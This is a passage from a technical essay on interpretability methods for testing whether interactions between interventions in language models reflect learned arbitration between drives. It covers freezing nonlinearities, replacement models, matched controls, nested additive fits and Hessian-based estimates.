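Rᵢ = Vᵢ/(1 + Gᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the value of the option and Gᵢ is a weighted sum of the responses to all the options. Suppose there are two options and every weight is 1. If option one has a value of 6 and option two has a value of 0, the response to option one is 2. If both have a value of 6, each response is 1.5. Option two therefore reduces the response to option one without changing its value. Starting with both values at 0 and raising each to 6 gives I = 1.5 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −0.5 on the response to option one.

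The full model adds a slower circuit, so that recent rewards also affect the denominator. To test it, the researchers had two monkeys choose between amounts of two juices. They mixed identical test choices into blocks in which the other rewards varied either a little or a lot. In the blocks with less variation, the monkeys' choices were more sensitive to differences in value, as the model predicts. The researchers measured choices, not neural activity. They cite earlier recordings in which the firing rates for one option depended on the values of the others, but describe the circuit behind the adaptation as unknown.

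Evidence from people counts against this form of normalization, at least in learning. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, compared it with range normalization, which measures a reward by its position between the lowest and highest rewards on offer:

divisive: R/(sum of all rewards)

range: (R − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

Suppose a person learns about an option worth 50 points next to one worth 14. The normalized value of the 50-point option is 0.78 under the divisive rule and 1 under the range rule. Adding a third option worth 32 points lowers the divisive value to 0.52 and leaves the range value at 1. Participants first learned about options in groups of two or three, then chose between options from different groups. They chose the best options from groups of three slightly more often than equally good options from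 groups of two, whereas they should have chosen them less often if they had used the divisive rule.

Across eight experiments with 500 participants in total, the results favoured the range rule. But the fit was imperfect, because participants chose middle options almost as rarely as the worst ones, which suggests that a further nonlinear step shapes the values.

These results weaken the argument from brains but do not refute it. They concern how people learn the value of rewards, whereas much of the work on divisive normalization concerns how people compare options whose values they can already see. Range normalization also involves a shared division, since the best and worst rewards set the scale for all the others. The analogy is also weak because a monkey choosing between two juices may be comparing options that serve the same drive, so even a correct account of that choice would not show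 how a brain arbitrates between different drives.

Still, an interaction can be both mechanical and part of arbitration, as the objection says. Training can change which signals reach a shared operation, such as a division or a softmax, and how strong they are. The test for arbitration is therefore whether training shaped these signals so that the operation would weigh one drive against another.

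We can show the difference by modifying the earlier example of a vector with no effect of its own. The stream starts at (0, 4, 0, 0), and a component divides it by its length and reads the first entry. Drive A adds 3 to the first entry, and drive B adds 1 to the third. A alone gives a readout of 0.60, and both together give 0.59, so the interaction I is only about −0.01. Now suppose training has produced a neuron that adds 12 to the fourth entry whenever B is active. Both drives together then give a readout of 0.23, so I is −0.37.

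Any vector of length 12 along the fourth entry would have the same effect on the readout, so the interaction at the division step is mechanical. But an arbitrary signal of the same size as B would not activate the neuron, so the interaction between the two drives is learned. For this to count as arbitration, the neuron's activation would also have to depend on the strength of A, for example by occurring only when B is stronger than A.

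A learned input to a shared denominator is evidence of arbitration between drives only if experiments also show that the signals it depends on are drives. Entropy neurons feed the normalization denominator to limit overconfident predictions, and backup heads respond to missing signals, but both serve a single task.

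## Freezing or removing one nonlinearity at a time

An experimenter can find out which operation an interaction passes through by freezing one operation at a time and measuring the interaction again. For example, if the interaction I disappears when a normalization denominator is held fixed, it must have passed through the denominator. This does not show whether training shaped the signals that pass through the operation.

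### The procedure

The test has three steps:

1. Run the network with neither intervention and record the quantity to freeze, such as the denominator at every token position or the attention weights of every head.
2. Repeat all four runs (neither, A, B and both), using the recorded values in place of the ones the network would compute.
3. Calculate I from the new outcomes and compare it with the ordinary I.

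The frozen run with neither intervention should reproduce the original output exactly, which is a useful check on the code.

In the first layer normalization example, the stream starts at (0, 4, 0), A adds 3 to the first entry, and B adds 12 to the third. One component divides the stream by its length and reads the first entry.

| Intervention | Readout, length free to change | Readout, length held at 4 |
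|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| I | −0.37 | 0 |

All four runs need the same frozen value. If the experimenter held the length at 4 only in the two runs with B, A alone would still give 0.60 but A and B together would give 0.75, so the freezing itself would create an interaction of I = +0.15.

The shared value also sets the size of the effects. Holding the length at 13, its value with both interventions, still gives I = 0, but A then raises the readout by only 0.23. If the readout feeds into a unit with a threshold, this difference in size can change I. Values from the run with neither intervention are the natural choice because they leave the original output unchanged.

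Freezing can also remove an interaction by removing the effect of each intervention. In the earlier example of a head that reads twelve tokens, A and B each lower the attention score of a token that carries the answer, and I is −0.74. If the experimenter freezes the attention weights, changing the scores has no effect, so all four runs give the same output and I is zero. The experimenter therefore needs to report the separate effects of A and B alongside I.

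### Freezing one operation or all but one

Several operations can each be enough to produce an interaction, so freezing just one of them can be misleading. Suppose A and B each add 3 to the first entry of a stream that starts at (0, 4). One component divides the stream by its length and reads the first entry, and a later unit passes this number on, up to a maximum of 0.8. Freezing the maximum means that the unit always passes on its input unchanged, as it does with neither intervention.

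| Frozen | Neither | A | B | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Denominator | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
| Ceiling | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 | −0.37 |
| Both operations | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0 |

Freezing the denominator makes the interaction larger, because the signals no longer shrink and the ceiling cuts off more of their sum. Freezing the ceiling leaves the denominator as the only nonlinearity, and the interaction is still −0.37. Normalization can therefore produce an interaction by itself, which someone who froze only the denominator might miss. Freezing an operation tests whether the interaction needs it, while leaving it as the only nonlinearity tests whether it can produce an interaction alone. As the table shows, the results of these tests don't give each operation a unique share of the interaction.

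In a transformer, an experimenter would apply both tests to groups of operations, such as the final normalization denominators, the normalization denominators at the inputs of earlier blocks, the attention patterns and the MLPs' activation functions. Measuring the outcome as a logit difference already excludes the output softmax.

### How much of an effect passes through attention

The result of freezing depends on both the network and the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares two kinds of activation patching. Whole-state patching copies the entire residual stream at one word and layer from one input to another. Distributed alignment search copies only the part of the stream along one direction, which it learns by training the patch to produce the first input's answer.

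They applied both patches at 18,221 combinations of task, word and layer in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, then repeated them with all later attention weights frozen. Summed over these combinations, whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect, while the learned patches kept 61%. Before freezing, the learned patches had usually changed the output more than whole-state patching did, and freezing attention removed 58% of this excess.

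In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Tanyel and Ayvaz measured effects as a fraction of the change from switching the whole review to one with the opposite sentiment. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09, while copying only the part along the learned direction had an effect of 0.86. When attention was frozen, the effect of copying only that part also fell to 0.09. Copying that part had made the last word attend more to the verb, which copying the whole state did not do.

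Even in a linear network, copying part of the stream can have more effect than copying the whole, so this result alone doesn't show an interaction. Suppose the two inputs' states differ by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two entries, so copying the whole difference raises the output by 1. The difference is also the sum of two perpendicular parts, (0.854, 0.354) and (0.146, −0.354). Copying the first part raises the output by 1.21, and copying the second lowers it by 0.21. The two effects add up to 1, so I = 0.

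The experiment patched one site at a time and did not measure I. It still shows that attention can play a small role in one kind of intervention and a larger role in another. A vector trained to have a large effect may work by redirecting attention. If so, it would interact with a second vector that changes the values at the same word. By contrast, outside the name task, patching along the untrained direction given by the average difference between two classes of input had roughly the same effect as copying the whole state.

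### Local replacement models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, freeze nearly every nonlinearity at once. They build a local replacement model, which is a rewritten version of a language model for a single prompt. It differs from the original in three ways:

1. The attention patterns and normalization denominators keep the values they had on that prompt.
2. Learned features replace the MLPs. Each feature reads the stream at one layer, becomes active if its input passes a threshold, and adds a vector to the output of the MLP at that layer and at later ones. A separate network, trained to imitate the MLPs, supplies these features.
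3. A fixed correction makes up the difference between the features' combined output and the MLP's actual output.

The new model has exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Each feature's input is now a sum, to which an earlier feature s with activation aₛ contributes aₛw, where the weight w is constant for this prompt. If two earlier features contribute 2 and 3, removing both lowers the later feature's input by 5, so their direct effects on that input don't interact.

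The thresholds are the only nonlinearities left. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built similar models for an image generator, with ReLU features, and noted that the whole model is affine as long as the same features stay active. Two vectors added to such a model can therefore interact only if the set of active features differs across the four runs. An experimenter could look up which features switched on or off and trace the interaction to them.

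However, freezing the attention patterns hides why the heads attend where they do. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". A local replacement model shows that the information came from the first "Sally", but not why the heads attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this omission makes the analysis useless for many prompts.

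Their remedy is to write each attention score as a sum of products, each combining a feature at the query position with one at the key position. For "Sally", one important product combined features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. Interventions on the two features would interact through this product, and freezing the attention pattern would hide the interaction. The products explain the scores but not the softmax, which makes the attention to each token depend on the other tokens' scores.

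Kamath and colleagues also found signs that heads compensate for one another. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to remove the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to do this in fewer than half as many. They suspect that without freezing, later heads begin to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

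The fixed corrections are another limitation because an intervention can't change them, so the local replacement model omits any part of an MLP's response to the intervention that the features fail to capture. Ameisen and colleagues warn that matching outputs on one prompt doesn't guarantee matching mechanisms. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model without the corrections or the freezing, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of their test prompts. Researchers therefore have to compare an interaction measured in a local replacement model with the same interaction in the original network.

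Some experiments freeze the features as well, which removes much more than nonlinearity. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen-3 models should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. When a model wrongly gave "a" the higher probability, multiplying the activations of its features for "accountant" by five made "an" much more likely. With all other features frozen, the same change did harm as often as it helped.

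Most of the effect therefore passed through later features. If two interventions met only at one of those features, freezing it would give I = 0 even if its response were linear. In anti-erasure, for example, a neuron partly cancels a head's contribution, and holding the neuron's output fixed when the head is ablated removes the interaction. Freezing a denominator or an attention pattern, by contrast, fixes only a multiplier, so the rest of the signal still passes through.

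### Changing only the gradient

We can also freeze a nonlinearity only in the backward pass, which computes slopes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* uses this to estimate how much each connection in a network matters when several change together. Its method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies the slopes in three ways.

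For attention, the method uses the higher softmax temperature described earlier, set to 2 in the experiments. For normalization, it treats the denominators as constants, so the slope for one component excludes the rescaling of all the others.

For products, the method halves the slope. Suppose an attention score is the product of a query 4X and a key 5X, with X = 3. The score is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The slope is 120, so the usual estimate of this drop, X times the slope, is 3 × 120 = 360. This counts the whole product twice, once for the query and once for the key, and halving the slope corrects it. If X affected only the query, the usual estimate would correctly be 180, and halving would reduce it to 90. The paper acknowledges that halving is too coarse when a component affects one factor more than the other.

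GIM did well on a benchmark for methods that find the connections responsible for a task. The table gives average scores over eleven combinations of task and model.

| Method | Circuit performance ratio |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Ordinary slopes | 0.93 |
| Slopes averaged along a path between two inputs | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.13 |

GIM was only about as good as the path method on a second score, which measures how closely the chosen connections reproduce the full model's behaviour. The paper suggests that GIM's advantage lies in distinguishing connections that help from those that hurt, since only the first score depends on this distinction.

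One set of tests removed GIM's three changes one at a time. Each version of GIM ranked the input tokens, and its score measured how much the prediction shifted when the top-ranked tokens were deleted. For Llama-3.2-1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the score fell from 0.69 with all three changes to 0.36 without constant denominators, 0.45 without halving and 0.68 without the higher temperature. The higher temperature often made little difference in other cases too. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the score was sometimes higher without constant denominators.

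The paper also measured interactions directly by ablating the two largest attention scores in a head, separately and together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. The test covered only cases where the high-weight tokens had nearly the same slope, which is where redundancy should be strongest, but every input contained such cases.

GIM assumes that an intervention changes all the interacting attention scores together, an assumption the paper calls naive. If an intervention changes only one of two redundant scores, the ordinary slope is closer than GIM's to the intervention's real effect.

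### GPT-2 without layer normalization

Researchers can also train a network to work with its normalization denominators permanently frozen. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced each denominator in GPT-2 Small with a constant, its average over 16 prompts. Replacing them all at once broke the model so badly that further training couldn't repair it, but replacing a few at a time, with training in between, worked. The final loss on web text was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalization. The model with constant denominators therefore gives the correct next token about 3% less probability, as a geometric average.

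*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extends this to all four sizes of GPT-2. Both columns give the loss on web text after the same amount of extra training.

| Model | With normalization | Without normalization | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer training did not close the gap. The XL model also failed badly on a few sequences from a broader collection of text, which raised its average loss there to 130.

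Comparing these models with the original GPT-2 Small shows how much freezing a denominator can distort the estimate of even a single effect. Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on a logit by keeping the final normalization denominator at its recorded value. These estimates differed from the true direct effects by 49% of the average effect size in the original model, and by zero in the models without normalization.

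Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a slope, did not become more accurate without normalization. The paper's test used 480 prompts from the name task and patched the residual stream before each layer. Compared with a model trained the same way that kept its normalization, the average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The result was unexpected because researchers had considered layer normalization a major cause of the errors. The remaining errors must come from other nonlinearities, such as attention and the MLPs.

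This result concerns curvature in general. For a patch v that isn't too large, the error of the slope estimate is about ½ vᵀ∇²F v, which depends on the curvature along v. The interaction between A and B is aᵀMb, which depends on the mixed curvature. One can be zero when the other is not:

- If F = h₁² + h₂² and both entries start at zero, the slope estimate for adding 2 to either entry is 0 and the true effect is 4. The two additions don't interact.
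- If F = h₁h₂, the slope estimate for each addition is exact. Both effects are zero, but the two additions together give 4, so I = 4.

There is an indirect connection, because a patch to the whole stream combines changes from many components. If v = a + b, then

½ vᵀ∇²F v = ½ aᵀ∇²F a + ½ bᵀ∇²F b + aᵀ∇²F b.

The last term is approximately the interaction between the two parts. The experiment measured only the total error, in which such terms can cancel, so removing normalization could have weakened many pairwise interactions while leaving the total about the same. The extra training also changed the weights, so other nonlinearities may now perform some of the computation that normalization did. To find out whether the interactions weakened, researchers would have to measure I for the same pairs of interventions in both versions of the model.

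### When freezing removes an interaction

An interaction that disappears under freezing may still be learned, because a network can learn to write a large vector that shrinks other signals. Take the earlier example with a stream that starts at (0, 4, 0, 0). A adds 3 to the first entry, B adds 1 to the third, and a trained neuron adds 12 to the fourth whenever B is active.

| Held fixed | Neither | A | B | Both | I |
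|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.23 | −0.37 |
| Denominator, at 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Neuron's output, at 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.01 |

Freezing the denominator gives the same result here as in the example without a trained neuron, so it can't distinguish the two networks. Holding the neuron's output fixed does distinguish them, but the experimenter has to find the neuron first.

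GPT-2's entropy neurons show that training can produce such neurons. Replacing the activations of three of them with their averages raised the loss in GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without layer normalization. That version was also more confident, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Fixing the denominators had therefore disabled a mechanism the network had learned.

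An interaction that persists when the denominators are frozen isn't necessarily evidence of arbitration. GPT-2's backup heads kept most of their response under this freezing, even though they serve a single task.

Freezing can also put the network in states that never occur in ordinary use. In the three-entry example, the two interventions together lengthen the stream from 4 to 13. With the denominator held at 4, the normalized stream is 3.25 times its usual length. If this happened at both the query and key positions of an attention head, the attention scores would be more than ten times their normal size. The softmax could then saturate and produce a new interaction in an experiment meant to remove one.

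Heimersheim's first attempt suggests the problem can be serious. Fixing every LayerNorm denominator at its average broke GPT-2, even though the length of the residual stream varies little between prompts, apart from a few special tokens. Freezing the denominators at their recorded values is less disruptive because it leaves the original run unchanged, but runs with interventions can still go wrong.

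Weaker interventions keep the frozen runs closer to normal but make the interaction I harder to measure, because it shrinks faster than the separate effects. An experimenter therefore needs a strength at which I is still measurable and freezing barely changes the separate effects of A and B.

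## Matched controls, fitted additive models and comparison networks

Freezing can't show whether training shaped the signals that meet at an operation. To find out, an experimenter needs to compare the interaction with unrelated pairs of interventions, the predictions of a simple additive rule, or networks whose objectives are known.

### Unrelated pairs of the same size

A mechanical interaction would appear for any two vectors with the same lengths and angles, so the direct test is to measure I for many other pairs. Each control pair should match the original in layer, vector lengths, the angle between the vectors and the effect of each vector alone. The angle between each vector and the stream should also match, because normalization depends on it.

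Lengths and angles are easy to match. Let c be the cosine between a and b, and let r₁ and r₂ be random unit vectors at right angles to each other. The control pair is then

a′ = ‖a‖ r₁, b′ = ‖b‖ (c r₁ + √(1 − c²) r₂).

It is harder to match controls on the effects of single vectors, because most random directions have little effect. *Steering the Language Axis* compares its steering vector with random vectors of the same length, which are nearly orthogonal to the language direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions. This is a good check that adding an arbitrary vector of that length doesn't change the language. But two vectors that each have little effect will usually interact little too, so almost any pair of working steering vectors would show a larger interaction than a random pair.

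Features that the network uses make better controls. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models correct themselves while being steered, ablated 26 learned features linked to self-correction. The rate of self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random sets of 26 features that were active as often and as strongly gave a rate of 4.2%, which was not significantly different from the original. The same matching would work for pairs.

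Matching controls on weight size alone can still fail. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, studied individual rows of MLP output matrices in 22 models of text or DNA. Each row sets one entry of the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. In each model, they compared one row with unusually large outputs to the five other rows in its layer with the largest weights, using a measure that also includes the MLP's input matrices. Zeroing a control row typically raised the model's loss by about 0.1%, while zeroing a chosen row raised it by up to 699%. Controls for an interaction therefore have to match the measured effects as well as the weights.

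In an invented example, two steering vectors raise a logit difference by 1.5 and 1.2 when applied separately and by 1.9 together, so I = −0.8. The experimenter suspects that the traits they represent compete, and measures 200 unrelated control pairs with the same lengths, angle and layer and with single effects within 10% of the originals. The controls' interactions average −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 42 of the 200 (21%) are −0.8 or lower, so the result gives no reason to think that these two traits are special. If I had been −1.5 and no control had come close, the interaction would probably depend on what the vectors represent.

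An interaction inside the control range could still be partly learned. Of the −0.8, for example, −0.6 might come from the architecture and −0.2 from training. The controls also come from a trained network, so some of their interactions may be learned, which widens the range. An interaction outside the range isn't evidence of drives. The name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 Small, for example, would probably fall outside it, since Gong and colleagues describe a random set of heads as roughly additive.

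Sometimes the network contains no matching pairs. In one layer of the language model SmolLM2-1.7B, Tzanakakis and colleagues examined three rows with large outputs. Among these rows, one pair had a cosine of +0.395 and another had −0.398, the highest and lowest values among 19,900 pairs of large rows in that layer. The standard deviation of the cosines was only 0.022, so an experimenter would have to construct artificial controls.

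### A pair-ablation test on refusal

Safety training often opposes a model's earlier tendency to comply, so refusal is a natural place to look for competing drives. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) measured refusal as the average logit of words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They ranked MLP neurons by their estimated contributions to this difference. The ranking assumes that the contributions add, so they tested this by ablating pairs of highly ranked neurons in different layers.

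The test covered 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, with 16 prompts. The largest interactions were between late layers, such as 25 and 27 in Llama. If the interactions formed a systematic correction to the additive estimate, their sum on each prompt should correlate with what the paper calls the single-neuron deficit, but the correlation was only 0.20 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pair interactions are noisy and do not sum to a coherent correction.

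This is weak evidence against a systematic interaction. With 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The test also had no control pairs, so it can't show whether any single interaction is unusually large for neurons with those effects.

A related test shows why controls should come from the same layers as the pair being tested. Among 105 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, the size of the interaction averaged 6% of the joint effect for neurons in the same layer and 26% for neurons in different layers. Liu and colleagues argue that same-layer effects add exactly because ablating one neuron doesn't change the other's input, but both outputs still pass through any later nonlinearity, including the final normalization. A cross-layer pair compared with same-layer controls could look unusual only because its neurons are in different layers.

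### Fitting one curve before fitting pairs

Four runs give a single value of I, which can't distinguish a curve that bends every effect from an interaction specific to one pair. More strengths of each intervention can. Let s and r be the strengths of A and B, and consider three models of the outcome:

1. Additive: Y = f(s) + g(r)
2. Additive through one curve: Y = φ(f(s) + g(r))
3. With a pair term: Y = φ(f(s) + g(r) + J·s·r)

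The functions f and g can have any shape, φ is an increasing curve, and J is a number. Each model contains the previous one as a special case, so the larger model fits the data at least as well. The experimenter therefore leaves some combinations of strengths out of the fit and checks which model predicts them best.

Suppose the outcome runs from 0 to 1 and the runs give these values:

| | A at 0 | A at 1 | A at 2 |
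|---|---|---|---|
| B at 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| B at 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| B at 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

I is +0.24 when both strengths are 1 and −0.42 when both are 2. The additive model, using the first row and column, predicts 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.05 = 1.41 for the strongest combination, which is impossible. Yet the outcome depends only on the total strength; for example, every combination with a total of 2 gives 0.73. One S-shaped curve fits all nine values with J = 0.

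Geneticists face the same problem, which they call epistasis. The joint effect of two mutations often differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of epistasis. In global epistasis, each mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden trait, and a single curve converts that trait into the measured outcome. In network epistasis, no choice of curve eliminates the terms for pairs or larger groups of mutations.

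They recommend fitting as much as possible with one curve before adding pair terms. For L mutations, the hidden trait requires about L parameters, while the pair terms require about L². A model without the curve has to approximate it with many pair and higher-order terms, so mutations whose effects combine only through the shared curve can seem to interact specifically.

Schulte and colleagues' main example is a fluorescent protein with a red and a blue version that differ by 13 mutations. An earlier study measured all 8,192 combinations of these mutations and found pair and higher-order terms even after correcting for a curve. It also found that evolution could get from one colour to the other only through a narrow set of working intermediates, and attributed this bottleneck to epistasis. Schulte and colleagues then simulated proteins with only an additive trait and a curve. Across a wide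 range of settings, most of these proteins also had bottlenecks, so a bottleneck doesn't require specific interactions between mutations. They also warn that the choice of curve can affect the results.

A good fit with one curve doesn't rule out multiplication inside the network. The earlier two-activation example, F = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5h₁h₂, can also be written as

F = 2(1 + h₁/2)(1 + h₂/2) − 2.

The logarithm of F + 2 is a sum of one term for each activation, so the second model fits perfectly. That model would also fit a network in which one drive scales down another, as in Y = p(1 − q), as long as p is positive and q is below 1. A learned gate of this kind would therefore look like a shared curve.

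### Nested models in three real networks

Tzanakakis and colleagues fitted nested models to the increase in loss when they intervened on DNABERT-2, which was trained to fill in masked stretches of DNA. Zeroing one row in layer 9 raised the loss by 0.022, and zeroing another raised it by 0.006. Zeroing both raised it by 2.040, so the interaction I was +2.01. When they halved both rows instead, I was only +0.05.

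They then ablated many combinations of ten rows, including these two. They used 78 to fit the models, 20 to tune them and 20 to test them, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The table gives the median R² on the test combinations. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Model | Rows halved | Rows set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of measured single effects | −0.21 | −0.45 |
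| The same sum times one fitted number | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| A fitted effect for each row, added | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| The same, with 45 pair terms | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The model with pair terms had a smaller average error than the fitted additive model in all 100 splits. Its largest pair term was for the two rows in layer 9, although the model was fitted without the run that ablated only those two.

None of these models includes a curve, since multiplying the sum by one number only rescales it, so some of the 45 pair terms may be approximating one. With constant curvature, the interaction would quadruple to about 0.21 from half to full ablation, but it grew 38-fold. A loss that stays nearly flat until the total damage passes a threshold could explain this. If one increasing curve is responsible, replacing one of the two rows with a row that does more damage alone can't reduce the joint damage, which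 an experimenter could check without fitting anything.

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, applied the same approach to GPT-2 Small's name task, using 239 combinations of ablated name movers, negative name movers and backup heads. A model in which each group had its own dose curve reached a held-out R² of 0.752. Adding a product term for name movers and negative name movers raised this to 0.887. Adding one for name movers and backup heads instead raised it only to 0.774, although ablating both groups completely produced a clear interaction of about −1.06 logits. The backup heads matter most when the name movers are fully ablated, so how much that term improves the fit depends on how many such combinations the experimenter includes.

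Adding pair terms to the additive model made no detectable difference in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Erramilli steered the model at eight layers along directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, and measured how much it favoured the opening words of a refusal. At a steering strength left out of the fit, R² was 0.9829 for the additive model and 0.9835 with pair terms. This result doesn't count against competing drives, because all eight vectors moved the model along the same kind of contrast and none strengthened one drive separately from another.

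### Pair terms without drives

Even if a pair term remains under every increasing curve, it may not involve drives, as in the earlier normalization examples. The three rows in SmolLM2-1.7B are a real example. The table gives the percentage increase in loss on Wikipedia text, with I in percentage points.

| Rows set to zero | First alone | Second alone | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 698.9 | 287.2 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
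| 227 and 749 | 698.9 | 2.2 | 772.9 | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 287.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | −287.3 |

Removing row 749 slightly damages the intact model but almost completely repairs the model that lacks row 161. No increasing curve can explain this reversal. Tzanakakis and colleagues suspected an error in restoring the weights, but a second implementation gave exactly the same values. They don't propose a mechanism, and they didn't test one possibility, that rows with such large outputs strongly affect later normalization denominators. The measurement covers only three rows of one matrix and how well the model predicts text, and it shows no sign of competing aims.

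Whether an additive model needs a pair term also depends on how the experimenter divides the network into features. Erramilli examined small transformers compiled from programs that detect an A followed by a B. With one feature for "the previous token is A" and another for "the current token is B", an additive model explained only about half of the variation in the detector. Adding the product of the two features explained all of it. The network also contains a feature for the completed pattern, and an additive model that included this feature needed no product, although the network was performing the same computation for the same single task.

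### Networks with known objectives

The most direct approach would be to compare networks of the same architecture, some trained on one objective and others on two. None of these studies does this, although the design is simple.

The networks could be small agents in mazes with food and water. All groups would have the same architecture, mazes and amount of training. Each group would have perhaps ten networks, because different random starting weights can lead to different interactions.

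| Group | Reward | Signals to intervene on |
|---|---|---|
| One objective | Food only, with two cues to where it is | The two cues |
| Two objectives, fixed weights | Food and water, each always worth the same | The pulls toward food and water |
| Two objectives, varying weights | Food and water, with values that depend jointly on hunger and thirst | The pulls toward food and water |

The experimenter would first have to check what each network had learned. The maze network that Turner studied was trained on a single reward but seemed to have learned two goals, and a network trained on two rewards might learn a single utility. After finding states that worked as separate drives, the experimenter would measure I for pairs with matched lengths, angles, layers and single effects in all three groups.

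If the interaction I were about equally large in every group, its size would not indicate the number of objectives. If it were larger in both groups with two objectives, the second objective would matter, but possibly only because more features had to share the same dimensions. Another group, with one objective that required as many features, could test this. If I were larger only in the networks with varying weights, it could help detect arbitration, and the other groups would show how often the test gives a false positive.

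However, a network can arbitrate without showing any interaction. In the earlier formula, Δ = g·p − (1 − g)·q, suppose each drive's weight is its share of the total strength, so that g = p/(p + q). Then

Δ = (p² − q²)/(p + q) = p − q.

The network still arbitrates between the two drives, but the effects of strengthening them add exactly. Only changing g directly could distinguish it from a network that subtracts q from p. With g = p²/(p² + q²) instead, raising p from 1 to 3 and q from 1 to 2 gives I = +0.26. The third group should therefore have a reward that favours a non-additive rule like this one, since otherwise training would not push the network to learn more than subtraction.

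### Estimating many interactions from curvature

Matched controls and comparison networks both require measuring interactions for many pairs of components. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 364 attention heads and MLPs, which form 66,066 pairs, and each pair needs its own joint run.

Second derivatives give an estimate of I that takes less compute. If a and b are short, I is approximately aᵀHb, where H is the Hessian at the starting point. The full matrix is far too large to compute, but a Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives Hb directly. It takes the gradient of the outcome, computes that gradient's dot product with b, and differentiates the result. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, this takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass.

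In the example F = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5h₁h₂, the slope along h₁ is 1 + 0.5h₂. Adding 2 to h₂ raises this slope by 1, so it adds 2 to the effect of raising h₁ by 2. This is the exact interaction because the curvature is constant. If a scalar sets the strength of each component's intervention, one Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives a component's estimated interactions with all the others. For a single prompt, 364 HVPs, one per component, would cover all 66,066 pairs.

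*When Attribution Patching Lies* uses HVPs to correct the slope estimate for a single patch δ by adding the curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ.

The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The method in the last column splits the patch into five smaller steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each one.

| Model and task | Slope only | One correction | Five steps |
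|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

One correction helped in most cases but doubled the error for Pythia-410M, where the patches were so large that the curvature at the start poorly predicted the rest of the path. Five steps fixed the overshoot but left most of the error in Gemma's factual recall.

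The paper also offers a warning score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the slope estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about a third of those were that far off.

These results don't show how accurate HVPs are for pairs. The paper identifies the terms δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which estimate the interactions between components, but does not measure them. It says that measuring them would take a number of HVPs quadratic in the number of components, but fewer would be enough because each HVP can return a whole row of pairs.

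Erramilli tested HVPs on pairs in an artificial system with 64 components and known interactions. Only four of the 2,080 possible single and pair terms were nonzero. Erramilli aimed to find the interacting pairs and predict the outcomes of new combinations with an R² of at least 0.95.

| Method | Measurements needed |
|---|---|
| Test every pair | 2,016 |
| Change many components at once and solve for a few terms | 64 to 72 |
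| HVPs along chosen directions, plus one backward pass | 12 to 24 |

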